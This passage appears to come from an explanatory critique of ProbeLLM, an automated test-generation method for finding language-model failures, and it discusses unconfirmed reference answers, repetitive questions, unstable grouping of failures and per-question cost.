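The 6.4% of reference answers that were not confirmed as correct matter more when the target model is strong. Suppose all of them are wrong and the target answers those questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B failed 80% of its questions on average, so about 8% of its reported failures would be false. GPT-5.2, tested in the same way, failed 29%, so about 22% of its reported failures would be false. As models improve, people will have to check a larger share of the reported failures.

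The published examples leave some doubt about the reference answers too. ProbeLLM is supposed to use only questions with a well-defined answer, but one example asks for the design of a library database, which has many acceptable solutions. The target's design does contain a flaw, since it stores authors in two places. The other example has placeholders where the question and answers should be, so a reader can't check it.

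ProbeLLM's results also suggest that generated tests become repetitive. On one of the five benchmarks, searching deeper slightly lowered the failure rate, which Huang and colleagues attribute to redundant questions. When they trained models on the failures, the gains peaked at 150 to 200 examples and then shrank a little, possibly because the extra examples were too similar. The Macro strategy is meant to reduce repetition, but the study doesn't compare the variety of its questions with that of real users' questions.

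The number of groups is only a rough count of distinct weaknesses, because the grouping changes with the software's settings. When Huang and colleagues varied those settings, pairs of failures that were grouped together under at least one setting were grouped together under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the target.

The share of failures left ungrouped ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each question cost less than 10 cents to generate and check, so a full run of 500 costs under $50. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a run produced about 150 failures in 11 described groups, and about 150 more that somebody would have to read one by one.
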